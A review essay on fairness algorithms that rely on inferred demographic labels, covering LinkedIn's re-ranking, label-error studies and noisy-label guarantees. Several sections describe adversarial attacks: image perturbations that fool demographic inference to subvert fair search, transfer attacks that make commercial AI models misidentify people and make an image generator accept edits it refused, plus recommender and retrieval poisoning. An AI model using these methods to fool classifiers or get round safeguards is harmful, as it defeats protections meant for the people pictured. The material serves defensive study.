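The problem extends beyond approvals to models that predict a number, such as a credit score. For these models, demographic parity means that predictions have the same distribution in every group. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* the general result that a model can satisfy demographic parity for the most probable group labels and violate it for the true groups. They regard the result as folklore but could not find a published proof, so they give one using two counterexamples.

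In one example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group b and between 0.5 and 1 in group a. The software labels everyone who scores above 0.5 as a, so it labels all of group a correctly but mislabels half of group b. A correction that uses the true groups would put half of each group above 0.625. With inferred labels, the same correction puts 50% of group a above 0.625 but only 25% of group b. These are the same people who had the top scores before the correction, so it does not help group b at the top of the scale.

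In the other example, the correction reverses the gap. Group a starts with higher scores, and the algorithm gives the two inferred groups identical distributions. Afterwards, 60% of group b is in the upper half of the scores, compared with 40% of group a. An organisation that knows only the inferred labels cannot tell whether the algorithm has left the gap in place or reversed it.

Generali Lince and colleagues found the same weakness when predicting violent crime rates for 1,994 US communities. Correcting by inferred label gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than an existing method that uses group probabilities.

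### LinkedIn's re-ranking rule

Fair re-ranking has the same problem, in a setting where position matters as well as selection. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe how LinkedIn applies it to recruiters' searches for job candidates. A model scores every candidate who matches the search, and LinkedIn sets a target share p for each group, equal to the group's share of those candidates. For every k, the first k results must include at least p × k members of each group, rounded down. If 40% of the matching candidates are women, the first five results must include at least two women and the first 25 at least ten.

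The researchers proposed four algorithms to enforce this rule. DetConstSort, short for deterministic constrained sorting, is the only one that they proved can always meet the minimums for any number of groups. It works as follows:

1. Count up through the positions until some group's minimum rises by one.
2. Put that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate in the next empty place.
3. Move this candidate up past anyone with a lower score, unless the move would push that person below the last position that satisfies their own group's minimum.

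Suppose group A has a target of 60% and candidates who score 95, 90, 85 and 80, while group B has a target of 40% and candidates who score 70 and 65. Ranked by score alone, the first five are four members of A followed by one of B. DetConstSort produces the order 95, 90, 70, 85, 65, with the 70 in third place because the first three results must include someone from B.

Now suppose the software wrongly labels the candidate with 95 as a member of B. That candidate fills B's first place, the candidate with 70 fills its second, and the list returns to the original ranking of 95, 90, 85, 80, 70. This one error at the top has cancelled the whole correction, although according to the labels the first five still include two members of B.

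LinkedIn deployed DetGreedy rather than the more complex DetConstSort. DetGreedy fills each position with the best candidate from a group about to miss its minimum or, if there is none, from any group still below its maximum. It can fail with four or more groups, but LinkedIn applied it only to gender. In a three-week test in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, the share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The number of messages that recruiters sent and the number that candidates accepted did not change significantly.

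### Skew and attention

Skew compares a group's share of the first k results with its share of all candidates:

skew at k = (share of the group in the first k results) / (share of the group among all candidates)

A skew of 1 means proportional representation. In the example above, group B has a skew of 1 at position five when the labels are correct and 0.5 when the top candidate's label is wrong. Geyik and colleagues take the logarithm of this ratio, so parity is 0 in their paper. In LinkedIn's test, the average log skew for the worse-represented gender over the first 100 results rose from −0.259 to −0.011, or from about 77% to about 99% of its proportional share.

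Skew ignores the order within the first k results. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also measured attention, which assumes that a reader's interest falls at a constant rate down the list:

attention at position k = 100 × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × p

In this formula p is the share of attention that the first result receives, which they set at 0.015, or 1.5%. The 47th result then gets half as much as the first, and the first 100 together get 78% of all attention. A group's attention is the average over its members. Dividing the lowest group's average by the highest group's gives a single figure for the whole list, where 1 means all groups get equal attention.

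### Simulations with wrong labels

Ghosh and colleagues first tested DetConstSort on simulated people, with 1,000 in each of three or four racial groups. They gave everyone a random score and set a target racial mix for the first 300 places. They then varied the accuracy of the race labels from 10% to 100% and repeated each run 100 times.

Both representation and attention became fairer as accuracy rose. The hardest case was a target with one group at 60% and three much smaller ones. At some accuracy levels, re-ranking made the list less fair.

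That last result probably has little bearing on real tools. Suppose there are three groups of equal size, with a target of 60% for one of them and errors split evenly between the other two labels. If the labels have accuracy q, that group will on average fill a share of 0.2 + 0.4q of the places. This is 60% with perfect labels, 52% at 80% accuracy and 33% at one-third accuracy. The group gets 33% without re-ranking, so re-ranking reduces its representation only when the labels are less accurate than random guesses.

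Real errors can do more damage because they are not random. The invented scores were unrelated to group, so mislabelled people were no more likely than others to rank near the top. In a real ranking where one group has most of the high scores, its mislabelled members are the first to take the places reserved for another group.

### Chess players, founders and riders

Ghosh and colleagues therefore also used three real lists, downloaded in January 2021: 3,251 chess players with international ratings, 3,308 US start-up founders who had raised early funding, and 1,115 competitive horse riders. The source websites listed each person's gender, and crowd workers judged race from photographs.

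For each list, they compared the original ranking and five rankings produced by DetConstSort. One of the five used the websites' gender data and the workers' race labels, and the other four used inferred labels. Three of these inferred race with a name classifier (EthCNN, ethnicolr or NamePrism) and gender with Genderize. The fourth inferred both from photographs with DeepFace. The groups were combinations of race and gender, such as Black women.

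In the original chess ranking, White and Asian men held more than their share of the top places. DetConstSort brought every group's skew close to 1 when it used correct labels. With inferred labels, its rankings were much less fair in all four cases, and with EthCNN the ranking was less fair overall than the original.

EthCNN labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic men, who then took places that the algorithm had reserved for Hispanic men. Actual Hispanic men had less representation than in the original list. Similarly, the software had labelled some high-scoring men as women, so the algorithm counted women as already present near the top and moved actual women up less. Women received less attention than in the original ranking.

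The list of founders was nearly fair to begin with, so re-ranking was more likely to make it worse than better. All five people whom the software labelled as Hispanic men were white or Asian, and actual Hispanic men, who were under-represented at the start, gained nothing. Errors can also make the algorithm overcorrect. NamePrism labelled three high-scoring Black men as white or Asian, so the algorithm counted too few Black men near the top and moved two low-scoring ones to very high positions, which gave Black men more than their proportional share.

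For the riders, the inferred labels worked fairly well on average, and the overall scores were close to those with correct labels. But Asian men remained under-represented with every tool except NamePrism, which recognised six of the seven. In some cases the software labelled white women as Asian men, and the algorithm moved them up until white women were over-represented.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers should not use inferred groups in a fair-ranking algorithm unless the inferences are extremely accurate. Their strongest reason is that re-ranking can create a new disadvantage. They give Hispanic men as the example, although the paper describes this harm among chess players in its results and among the riders in its discussion.

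Ordinary quality checks, such as tracking customer satisfaction with the results, would not have caught any of this. The researchers measured how well each list preserved the original scores, and the inferred labels made almost no difference.

### How far the case studies go

Several of the findings above for individual groups depend on the labels of just two, three or seven people. The researchers dropped any group that made up less than 1% of a list, but the remaining groups could still be tiny. A different sample of riders might have put a different group at a disadvantage. The broader finding, that all four tools fell well short of what correct labels achieved on the chess list, is more reliable.

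The race labels are another weakness. Three workers judged each photograph, and the researchers kept a label if two of them agreed, which excluded between 2% and 6% of people. The study therefore checks race inferred from names against strangers' judgements of faces. The chess list is international, and some of the 15 men whom the workers labelled white and EthCNN labelled Hispanic may be Spanish or Latin American players whose names suggest a different category from their faces. A re-ranking that counted them as Hispanic would contradict the workers' labels but might match how the players identify themselves.

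The case studies also tested only DetConstSort. LinkedIn's DetGreedy enforces the same minimums with the same labels, so a mislabelled high scorer can take a reserved place there too. The effect should be smaller, though, with only two gender groups and more reliable labels. *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports that DetConstSort ranked images unfairly when it used inferred labels, even before anyone manipulated the pictures.

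### Whether to hide the attribute or infer it

Besides correcting a finished list by re-ranking it, a developer can build fairness into the model that produces the scores, or leave out the protected attribute altogether. *Hidden or Inferred* (Olulana, Cachel and colleagues, 2024) compared these options in learning-to-rank, where a model learns from examples how to order people.

They started from ListNet, a standard ranking model with no fairness goal, and used it in three ways:

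- **Oblivious:** the model never sees anyone's sex.
- **Hidden:** the model learns with true sex, but in use it receives the same constant value for everyone.
- **Inferred:** the model learns with true sex and receives inferred sex in use.

The researchers tested each version with and without DetConstSort afterwards. The seventh option was DELTR, a model that learns to reduce the difference in exposure between two groups while it learns to rank. It also received inferred sex when it was used to rank people. A person's exposure is 1 / log₂(position + 1), and the researchers divided the disadvantaged group's average exposure by the other group's, so the ideal ratio is 1.

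The data covered law students, professional basketball players, criminal defendants and Boston Marathon runners. In each dataset, the disadvantaged group was the sex underrepresented among the top true scores. The researchers flipped the recorded sex of a growing percentage of people in each group, from 0% to 100%, and measured fairness by true sex.

The methods that enforce fairness gave more equal exposure than hiding sex as long as no more than 15% to 20% of the labels were wrong. Beyond that, their advantage fell sharply. The paper more cautiously recommends inference only up to an error rate of about 10%.

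Errors of this size matter partly because the groups are so unequal. About 78% of the basketball players are men, so if the software mislabels 10% of each sex, 28% of the people it labels as women are men. If it mislabels 20% of each sex, that share rises to 47%, and almost half the help meant for women goes to men.

### Which methods tolerate errors

DELTR was the most sensitive to errors. On three of the four datasets, it learned to add points for members of the disadvantaged group, so members whom the software mislabelled lost the bonus, and fairness fell as errors rose. On the marathon data, DELTR still learned to deduct points for being a woman, so women whom the software mislabelled benefited.

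ListNet with inferred sex showed the same effect more strongly. It had learned the bias in the data, so a mislabelled member of the disadvantaged group escaped a penalty and moved up. Exposure became more equal as the labels became worse, until at error rates of 30% or more the originally advantaged group usually received less. A developer could not rely on this accidental improvement, because its size depends on how much weight the model gives to sex.

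Re-ranking gave the steadiest results. When ListNet used inferred sex and DetConstSort re-ranked its output, exposure barely changed with the error rate on any dataset. Mislabeling a man as a woman changes his ListNet score, but it also changes DetConstSort's target share of women, and the two changes often offset each other.

Some of that steadiness is of limited use. If every label is wrong, the two groups swap names and targets, and DetConstSort returns the same list as with perfect labels. If half of the labels are wrong, they carry no information, so the algorithm balances two random sets of people, which should leave the model's ranking largely unchanged. Under these conditions, re-ranking with poor labels tends to have little effect rather than do harm. By the divergence measure, which combines representation at every position, the oblivious model did about as well as re-ranking on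 three datasets and better on the basketball data.

This does not contradict the chess results. Olulana and colleagues compared re-ranking with other ways of using inaccurate labels, while Ghosh and colleagues compared re-ranking on inaccurate labels with re-ranking on correct ones. Olulana and colleagues also had only two groups and flipped the labels of the same percentage of each at random, whereas the chess list had many groups, some very small, and errors that fell mostly on particular ones. Olulana and colleagues' advice to prefer re-ranking when inference is unavoidable is sound for gender, but they did not test it on race.

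### When a gender service returns no answer

Olulana and colleagues also ran three commercial gender-inference services on the names in three of the datasets. Each service left some names unlabeled, and the researchers placed all of those people in the disadvantaged group so that no member of that group would miss out on help for lack of a label.

The table shows the share of people with the wrong sex after that step, calculated from the paper's counts.

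| Service | Basketball players | Defendants | Marathon runners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender API | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Behind the Name | 17% | 9% | 9% |
| Namsor | 47% | 12% | 32% |

Namsor made no mistakes on the basketball players and runners it labelled, yet it produced the worst data. It returned no answer for 60% of the names. Most of the unlabelled basketball players were men, and the rule labelled them all as women. Among the defendants, men were both the disadvantaged group and the large majority, so the same rule was usually right. Namsor labelled almost exactly 40% of the names in all three datasets, which suggests that a setting or usage limit, rather than the difficulty of the names, may have caused the gaps.

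The services' results broadly matched the simulations. On the basketball and marathon data, DELTR became less fair as the error rate rose, while the fairness of re-ranking after ListNet with inferred sex stayed nearly constant. A developer who chose a service by its accuracy on the names it recognises would have picked Namsor, but the error rate that matters to a fairness algorithm also depends on how the developer handles people whose names the service doesn't recognise.

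### Evidence from 2025

The usual way to measure whether a ranking is fair is to classify each person and count the labels. The count is unreliable when the mix of groups differs from the mix in the classifier's training data. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, 2025) proposes an estimator that corrects for this and handles several groups at once.

The top of a ranking often has a different mix of groups from the rest of the list, and inferred labels can understate the difference. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 60% of group B and mislabels 5% of group A as B. If B makes up 20% of all candidates, the classifier labels 16% of them B. If B makes up only 5% of the first 100 results, it labels 7.75% of those B, mostly by mistake. B's true skew, its share of the first 100 results divided by its share of all candidates, is 5 / 20, or 0.25, but the skew computed from the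 labels is 7.75 / 16, or 0.48. The shortfall therefore appears about a third smaller than it is, even before any algorithm has acted on the labels.

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) audited LinkedIn's recruiter search from outside in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, using about 26,000 candidates from 78 queries. They inferred gender from first names, and the labels matched the researchers' own judgement of names and profile pictures for 95% of the 5,700 people they checked. Their main analysis used specific job searches for which they could collect nearly the whole list of candidates.

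Women had less than their proportional share of the first 25 results in almost all these searches. The gap had almost disappeared by about position 75 to 100, but recruiters start at the top and may never reach the later pages.

The audit cannot show that wrong labels inside LinkedIn's system caused the shortage. It relies on LinkedIn's publications, some several years old, to describe the system, and the algorithm may have changed since 2019. Rounding in the published rule could explain some of the pattern. If women are 20% of the candidates, the rule requires only one woman in the first nine results (11%). But the shortfall it allows shrinks further down the list. Errors in the auditors' own gender labels are a less likely cause, since random errors would usually make a gap look smaller.

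The auditors had much more trouble inferring race. They used ethnicolr because they had no addresses, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 65.5% of the time. Agreement rose to only 72% when they merged Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates into one group. The two annotators agreed on the merged categories in 88% of cases, so some of the software's disagreement with them reflects the difficulty of judging race from a name and a picture. If the software is wrong even half as often as it disagrees with the annotators, its error rate still exceeds 10%, the highest rate at which Olulana and colleagues recommend inferring gender.

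Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in its survey. According to Behzad and colleagues, LinkedIn estimates race by combining these answers with a version of BISG. During a measurement, the system estimates each member's probabilities of belonging to each racial group, encrypts them, adds them up across members, and immediately discards the individual probabilities. LinkedIn can therefore measure racial disparities across many members, but it keeps no individual labels that a re-ranking algorithm could use.

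## Attacks that fool demographic inference to make image search unfair

The errors that spoiled the fair rankings of chess players and founders were accidental, but an attacker can cause the same kind of error on purpose with an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input, often invisible to people, that makes a model misclassify it. *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, by Avijit Ghosh, Matthew Jagielski and Christo Wilson, tested whether altering photographs in this way can make a fair image search engine favour light-skinned men.

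### What the attacker knows and controls

Image search engines collect pictures from the web. The attacker in the study runs a site that hosts pictures, and alters them before the search engine collects them. The attacker cannot change the data used to train the engine's models, and does not know which ranking model or fairness algorithm the engine uses or what other pictures are in its index.

Most earlier attacks on fairness needed more access than this one because they corrupted the training data. This attack also doesn't require many pictures, since an attacker who targets only a few searches has to control just some of the pictures that match them, not a share of the whole index.

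Ranking also spreads the harm to people whose pictures nobody altered, because an altered picture that moves up pushes others down. When an attacker fools an ordinary classifier, the errors affect only the altered pictures.

### Which errors help the attacker

Suppose a search returns 20 people, 15 light-skinned and 5 dark-skinned, and every light-skinned person has a higher relevance score than every dark-skinned person. A re-ranker that follows LinkedIn's rule reserves one of the first four places for a dark-skinned person, because dark-skinned people make up a quarter of the results. The table shows how different errors change the first four places.

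| Labels | People labelled dark | Places reserved for "dark" | Dark-skinned people in the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Five high-scoring light-skinned people labelled dark | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Four dark-skinned people labelled light | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone labelled light | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every label swapped | 15 | 3 | 1 |

In the second row, the re-ranker reserves two places for dark-skinned people but gives both to light-skinned people. In the third, it counts only one dark-skinned person in 20, too few to reserve a place in the first four. The errors are opposite, but in both cases no dark-skinned person gets a reserved place. The attacker also needs fewer errors than the table shows. With correct labels, one place is reserved, and a single light-skinned person labelled dark would take it. A single dark-skinned person labelled light would remove it, because the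 rule rounds 0.8 places down to zero.

An attacker can't succeed simply by causing as many errors as possible. Swapping every label produces the most errors but achieves nothing, because the two groups only exchange names and reserved places.

Random errors would usually push out the dark-skinned person in this example too, but they can backfire. Suppose the five dark-skinned people outscored the five lowest-ranked light-skinned people, and the errors labelled those five light-skinned people as dark. The re-ranker would count ten dark-skinned people, reserve two places and give both to people who really are dark-skinned. Relabelling only dark-skinned people as light avoids this risk, as does relabelling light-skinned people as dark if the highest scorers are among them.

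Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson therefore designed their attack to make a classifier mistake one chosen group for another while keeping its labels correct for everyone else. They trained a single model that can alter any picture in one step, because working out a separate alteration for each picture would take too much computation for a large collection.

### A re-ranker without labels

The main target was a re-ranker that never assigns anyone to a group. Karako and Manggala (2018) described it for Shopify, the online shopping company, in *Using Image Fairness Representations in Diversity-Based Re-ranking for Recommendations*. A standard image-recognition network turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, called features, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. The average features of pictures tagged as men form one reference point, and the average features of pictures tagged as women form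 another.

The algorithm then fills the list one place at a time with the picture that has the highest value of

λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × D

D is the smallest difference between the candidate and any picture already in the list. The difference between pictures i and j is Σᵥ |d(i, v) − d(j, v)|, where d(i, v) is the distance from picture i to reference point v and the sum is over all reference points. The weight λ controls how much relevance counts.

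With invented numbers, suppose the list starts with a man whose picture is at distance 10 from the men's reference point and 14 from the women's. Another man at the same distances has a D of 0, while a woman at distances 14 and 10 has a D of 4 + 4 = 8. With λ at 0.14, as in both the Shopify study and the attack study, her D adds 0.86 × 8 = 6.9 to her score, and she takes the next place unless the man's relevance exceeds hers by more than 49.

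Karako and Manggala tried this on 3,249 stock photographs. For one picture, the ten closest matches were all men. After re-ranking, the top ten had equal numbers of men and women, and nine were still relevant. An older method that diversifies results without regard to gender reached the same balance, but only six pictures were relevant. When the reference points were built from only a tenth of the tagged pictures, about 75, the balance held and seven results were relevant. These results come from a single search judged by hand, and Karako and Manggala tested only gender.

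Alterations that fool a demographic classifier can also mislead the re-ranker, even though it uses no labels. The re-ranker infers a person's group indirectly, from distance to a group's reference point, and alterations that fool one neural network often fool others, a property known as transfer. The 2022 attack relied on transfer. The researchers made their alterations against two public demographic classifiers, DeepFace and FairFace, and then used them on a search engine that contained neither.

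### The experiment

The researchers took 8,692 photographs that each show one person from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes. Crowd workers had judged each person's skin tone and gender. Light-skinned men made up 60% of the people, light-skinned women 29%, dark-skinned men 8% and dark-skinned women 3%. The two classifiers predict race, not skin tone, so the researchers counted white, East Asian and Middle Eastern people as light and Black, South Asian and Hispanic people as dark, a grouping they acknowledge is crude.

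Searches for "tennis player", "person eating pizza" and "person at table" returned 131, 75 and 124 pictures, respectively. Light-skinned men dominated the first 40 results of each. The first 40 results for "tennis player" included no dark-skinned women, although a search for "female tennis player" did return some.

The researchers re-ranked the unaltered results to get a fair list for comparison. They then altered 20%, 50%, 70% or all of the pictures for each search, re-ranked the results and examined the top of each list, at lengths from 10 to 50 results. The model that altered the pictures was not trained on any of these search results.

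### How the study measured effectiveness

The study measured skew and attention, as the study of chess players and founders had, but that study assumed that the first result receives 1.5% of all attention. This one assumed 36%, a figure from a study of clicks on Google. On that assumption, the first five results together receive 89% of attention, so the attention scores depend almost entirely on who appears in those five places.

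For either measure,

effectiveness = % change for light-skinned men − lowest % change among the other groups

where both changes are relative to the fair list. Suppose the attack raises the average attention of light-skinned men by 8% and of light-skinned women by 2%, and lowers it by 12% for dark-skinned men and 25% for dark-skinned women. Its effectiveness is 8 − (−25) = 33. When the paper reports a 30% increase in unfairness, it means a gap of that kind between two groups' changes. It does not mean that light-skinned men received 30% more attention.

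Percentage changes make groups of different sizes comparable, but the measure tends to produce large numbers because it always uses the group that did worst, and moving one person can greatly change a tiny group's score. Even a meaningless reshuffle would usually score above zero, because one of the three other groups would probably do worse. Some of the measured effect could therefore come from scrambling the order rather than from the direction of the errors.

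### What the attack achieved

Altering 20% of the pictures (15 in the pizza search) raised unfairness in attention by about 30% on this measure. Altering every picture raised it by more than 50% for some list lengths. As the list got longer, the effect on skew shrank, but the effect on attention grew slightly. The re-ranker could still balance a long list overall while light-skinned men kept the best places.

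Relevance never changed by more than 0.7%, so a company that monitored only the quality of its results would notice nothing.

The researchers tried four versions of the attack. One made dark-skinned men look like light-skinned men to the classifier, and another did the reverse. The third made everyone look like light-skinned men, and the fourth made light-skinned men look like any other group. All four worked about equally well. They helped light-skinned men, for the reasons in the 20-person example, and did not help any minority group.

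The choice of demographic classifier for preparing the attack made little difference. The researchers also ran the re-ranker with features from three networks. The network most similar in design to FairFace was slightly harder to fool than the others, which suggests that the attack doesn't need a shared design to transfer.

The search query mattered more. The attack did the most harm to the tennis results, where light-skinned people had the largest lead in relevance. It did the least harm to attention in the pizza results, where people from the minority groups already had higher relevance scores. They needed less help from the fairness algorithm, so disabling it harmed them less.

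### The untested case

The most obvious target for such an attack is a re-ranker that uses explicit labels from a demographic classifier. The researchers tested one, LinkedIn's DetConstSort, but put the results in an appendix because the ranking with inferred labels was already unfair before they altered any images, and altering more images made no difference. They warn against concluding from this that DetConstSort resists the attack.

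They expect a more accurate label-based system to be vulnerable, and their reasoning is sound. If the search engine used the same public classifier the attacker had used to develop the attack, the attack would not need to transfer to a different model. But testing this requires a classifier good enough to produce a fair ranking before any attack, and the study had none.

The study also covered only two skin tones and two genders, used a much smaller image collection than a real search engine's, and did not attack any working service. Apart from Shopify and LinkedIn, the researchers knew of few services that used fair ranking. They share their code only with researchers at research universities and at companies whose products might be vulnerable.

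### Transfer to commercial systems

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) makes the assumption that attacks transfer between models much more credible. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered photographs using only public image models and a basic technique about a decade old, then gave them to commercial AI models whose inner workings they did not know.

In one test, researchers altered photographs of ten public figures so that each would pass for each of the others, which gave 90 pictures. The four models that would name people failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, and named the person the researchers had chosen in 22% to 54%. Hiding a person's identity was therefore much easier than making the models mistake them for a chosen person. The alterations also worked on search engines. An altered photograph of one famous man made Google's reverse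 image search return results about another.

In one test of inferred gender, the researchers altered a computer-generated picture of a woman to resemble a picture of a man and showed Claude Opus 4.6 both versions side by side. Claude described two people who appeared to be of different genders. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT also took them for different people. In another test, an image generator applied stricter editing rules to people it inferred were women. It refused every request to edit the original pictures of women but accepted 81% of the same requests once the researchers had altered the pictures to look male to the model.

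The alterations are sometimes visible, and they work less well on pictures with prominent text. They also worked less well when the real person and the target were of different genders, but that pattern is tentative because it is based on only four women and six men. None of these tests involved a fair re-ranker, so the evidence for an attack on fairness in a commercial search engine is indirect.

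This kind of weakness can also exist in systems without a demographic classifier. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) turned a commercial-grade filter for explicit images into a crude detector of demographic groups, using only its ordinary inputs and outputs. They searched for image alterations that affected the filter's output differently depending on the pictured person's group, then inferred the group from that effect. Networks often learn about traits they weren't trained to recognise. The attack on Shopify's re-ranker exploits the same kind of learned information that the re-ranker puts to good use.

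### Attacks through queries, profiles, documents and names

Image searches for "CEO" used to return mostly white men, and search engines adjusted their results after criticism. But when Feng and Shah (2022), in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, added a country to the name of a profession, as in "CEO United States", they found high levels of gender bias on Google, Baidu, Naver and Yandex. They proposed three re-ranking algorithms, which reduced the bias in their tests. However, a re-ranker that balances men and women has to identify the gender of the people pictured, so someone able to alter the images could fool it.

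Self-reported data can also be false. In *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Wang and Ge (2026) created fake users for a recommendation service, choosing each one's gender and item interactions to widen the gap in recommendation quality between men and women. They had no access to the service's own model, so they trained the attack against a substitute they had built. The attack worsened fairness on two real datasets, including in models trained to be fair. They suggest that a competitor could plausibly use such an attack to damage a platform's reputation or get it into legal trouble. Their attack works by corrupting training data, whereas the image attack needs only a finished system.

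Similar problems affect systems in which a language model looks up documents before answering. According to *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of such attacks, one method plants plausible but biased documents in the collection, then adds more based on the model's own biased answers. Another tampers with the training of the component that finds documents, so that certain queries return biased material about a chosen group. These attacks make answers unfair without misleading anyone about a person's race or gender.

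Attacks on inference from names seem to have received much less attention, although a name is easier to change than a photograph. Changing a name can have a large effect on the inferred race, as it did for Hispanic and Asian women who took the surname of a partner of another race. A job candidate with two surnames could choose which one to list, and that choice might determine the candidate's rank on a site that inferred race from names and reserved places by group.

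A name can't be altered invisibly, though. The recruiter reads the same name as the software, so a candidate who adopts a name to gain a reserved place also changes how people see them. Using a false name on a loan application is fraud. The more likely manipulation in lending is the one Greenwald and colleagues suspect, where the lender games BISG through its choice of whom to approve, without altering any data.

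### Defences and what they cost

The best-tested defence is adversarial training, which adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data. It makes models harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 models.

| Test | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Loss compared with normal training of a similar network | Accuracy under attack |
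|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten categories) | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 32.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 46.7% |

These are averages for models trained to resist the most common type of attack, and they concern objects and animals, not faces. The CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points if the comparison covers only networks of exactly the same design. Accuracy may fall less when a model sorts people into a few groups than when it sorts pictures into 100 categories. But even the smallest loss in the table, 7.6 points, could matter, because it would raise a gender classifier's error rate from 5% to 12.6%. Olulana and colleagues recommend inferring gender only at error rates up to about 10%. The defence would then cause enough errors to undermine the fairness algorithm even without an attack.

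The extra errors may also affect some groups of people more than others. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that adversarial training widens the gaps in accuracy between categories. It also notes that measures to make a model fairer often give small groups more influence on it, which can make those groups easier to attack.

One response is to pursue robustness and fairness together. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023) found that malicious alterations reduced the fairness of classifiers that predict traits from faces. They proposed a form of robust training that takes fairness into account. Nobody seems to have tested such a defence on a fair re-ranker, where one mislabelled person near the top can take a reserved place.

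Other defences have a poor record. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers evaded ten proposed methods of detecting altered pictures, circumvented seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference, and then broke all 13 defences examined in a later review. Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but it usually covers only some of the changes too small for a person to notice, and these methods need a lot of computing power.

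An attacker can also try many versions of a picture. If a defence stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions works. The attacker in the search study could not test pictures on the engine's own models, but could upload them and look at the results.

Cryptographic signatures that tie a picture to the camera that took it would reveal later changes. Most pictures on the web are unsigned, so a search engine that dropped unsigned pictures would lose most of its index. Rejecting every altered picture would also penalise people who alter their own photographs for privacy, for example with Fawkes, a tool that disrupts unauthorised face recognition.

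A more practical safeguard is to have people label the pictures, because alterations too small for people to notice won't change their judgement. Labelling a whole index would be far too expensive, but a company could label the top results of its most common searches. Having three people judge each of the first 50 results for 1,000 searches would take 150,000 judgements. The company could use the labels directly in re-ranking, or to check whether the results were still fair, which its relevance scores don't measure. It would have to label new pictures as they arrived, and the labels would still record how strangers perceive the people in the pictures.

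## Fairness guarantees when group labels are noisy or deliberately corrupted

People can check the group labels on a few thousand search results, but not on the millions of records that may train a lending or hiring model. For such data, researchers have designed algorithms that tolerate some wrong labels. The strength of their fairness guarantees depends on how the errors arise. Random errors at known rates are the easiest to handle. Errors that follow a pattern are harder, because the developer must learn the pattern from a small sample with true labels. The hardest case is an adversary who sees all the training data and chooses whose labels to change.

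### Random errors at known rates

In the simplest model, every member of a group has the same probability of getting the wrong label, regardless of their other characteristics. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the developer knows this probability for each group and that it is always below one half.

In the earlier example of 1,000 loan applicants, the software mislabels 5% of group A and 40% of group B, and the lender approves 560 of 800 applicants in group A and 100 of 200 in group B. Celis, Huang and colleagues measure fairness as the lowest approval rate divided by the highest, which here is 0.71. The 80% rule, a common US test for disparate impact, requires at least 0.8. If the errors are random, the lender's records will contain about 572 approvals among 840 people labelled A (68%) and 88 among 160 labelled B (55%).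 The ratio calculated from these labels is 0.81, so the lender appears to pass.

Knowing the error rates allows the developer to recover the true figures. If x is the number of approvals in group A and y the number in group B, then 0.95x + 0.40y = 572 and 0.05x + 0.60y = 88, which gives x = 560 and y = 100. The same calculation on the 840 and 160 labelled people gives group sizes of 800 and 200. The general formula for group i is

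corrected rate = [(Hᵀ)⁻¹û]ᵢ / [(Hᵀ)⁻¹ŵ]ᵢ

H is the table of probabilities that a member of each group gets each label, û is the number of approvals under each label, and ŵ is the number of people under each label. The algorithm looks for the most accurate classifier whose corrected ratio is at least the target τ minus a small tolerance δ.

With enough data, the resulting classifier is very likely to fit the training data at least as well as the best fair classifier and to have a true ratio of at least τ − 3δ. For two groups with error rates η₀ and η₁, the data required grows roughly with the square of 1 / (1 − η₀ − η₁), so two error rates of 45% would require about 30 times as much data as the lender's 5% and 40%. Because the proof's constants are so large, the formula, taken literally, requires tens of billions of records even for a very simple model and a tolerance of 0.05, so the case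 for using the method rests on experiments.

The correction is also sensitive to the error rates it uses, and a small mistake in the rate for the larger group can greatly change the estimate for the smaller one. If the lender believed that the software mislabelled 10% of group A instead of 5%, the same arithmetic would put group B's approval rate at 37% instead of 50%.

Celis, Huang and colleagues tested the method on Adult, a standard US census dataset of 48,842 people used to predict who earns over $50,000. They flipped the recorded sex of 30% of women and 10% of men. An ordinary classifier had a ratio of 0.31. Enforcing fairness on the noisy labels raised it to 0.68, and the corrected constraint raised it to 0.85. Each lowered accuracy by four points. The results varied widely between runs. According to the paper, they measured fairness on a noisy version of the test data, so the true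 ratios may be lower.

On COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants, the method raised the worst racial group's ratio from 0.66 to 0.91 but reduced accuracy from 67% to 55%. Always predicting the more common outcome would be about 53% accurate, so the classifier lost most of its advantage over that baseline.

The main weakness of these guarantees is that they assume errors are random within each group. BISG's errors vary with income, which also affects a lender's decisions. Generali Lince and colleagues judge that the assumptions behind positive results on proxies are often too strong to hold in practice.

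### Rankings built from probabilities

Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, apply a similar model to rankings. Their algorithm uses each person's probability of belonging to each group instead of a label. For every position k and every group, it requires that

sum of the probabilities of the people in the first k places ≤ U × (1 + margin)

U is the number of places the fairness rule allows the group, for example k/2 when two groups should be equally represented. The algorithm then searches for the most relevant ranking that meets these limits.

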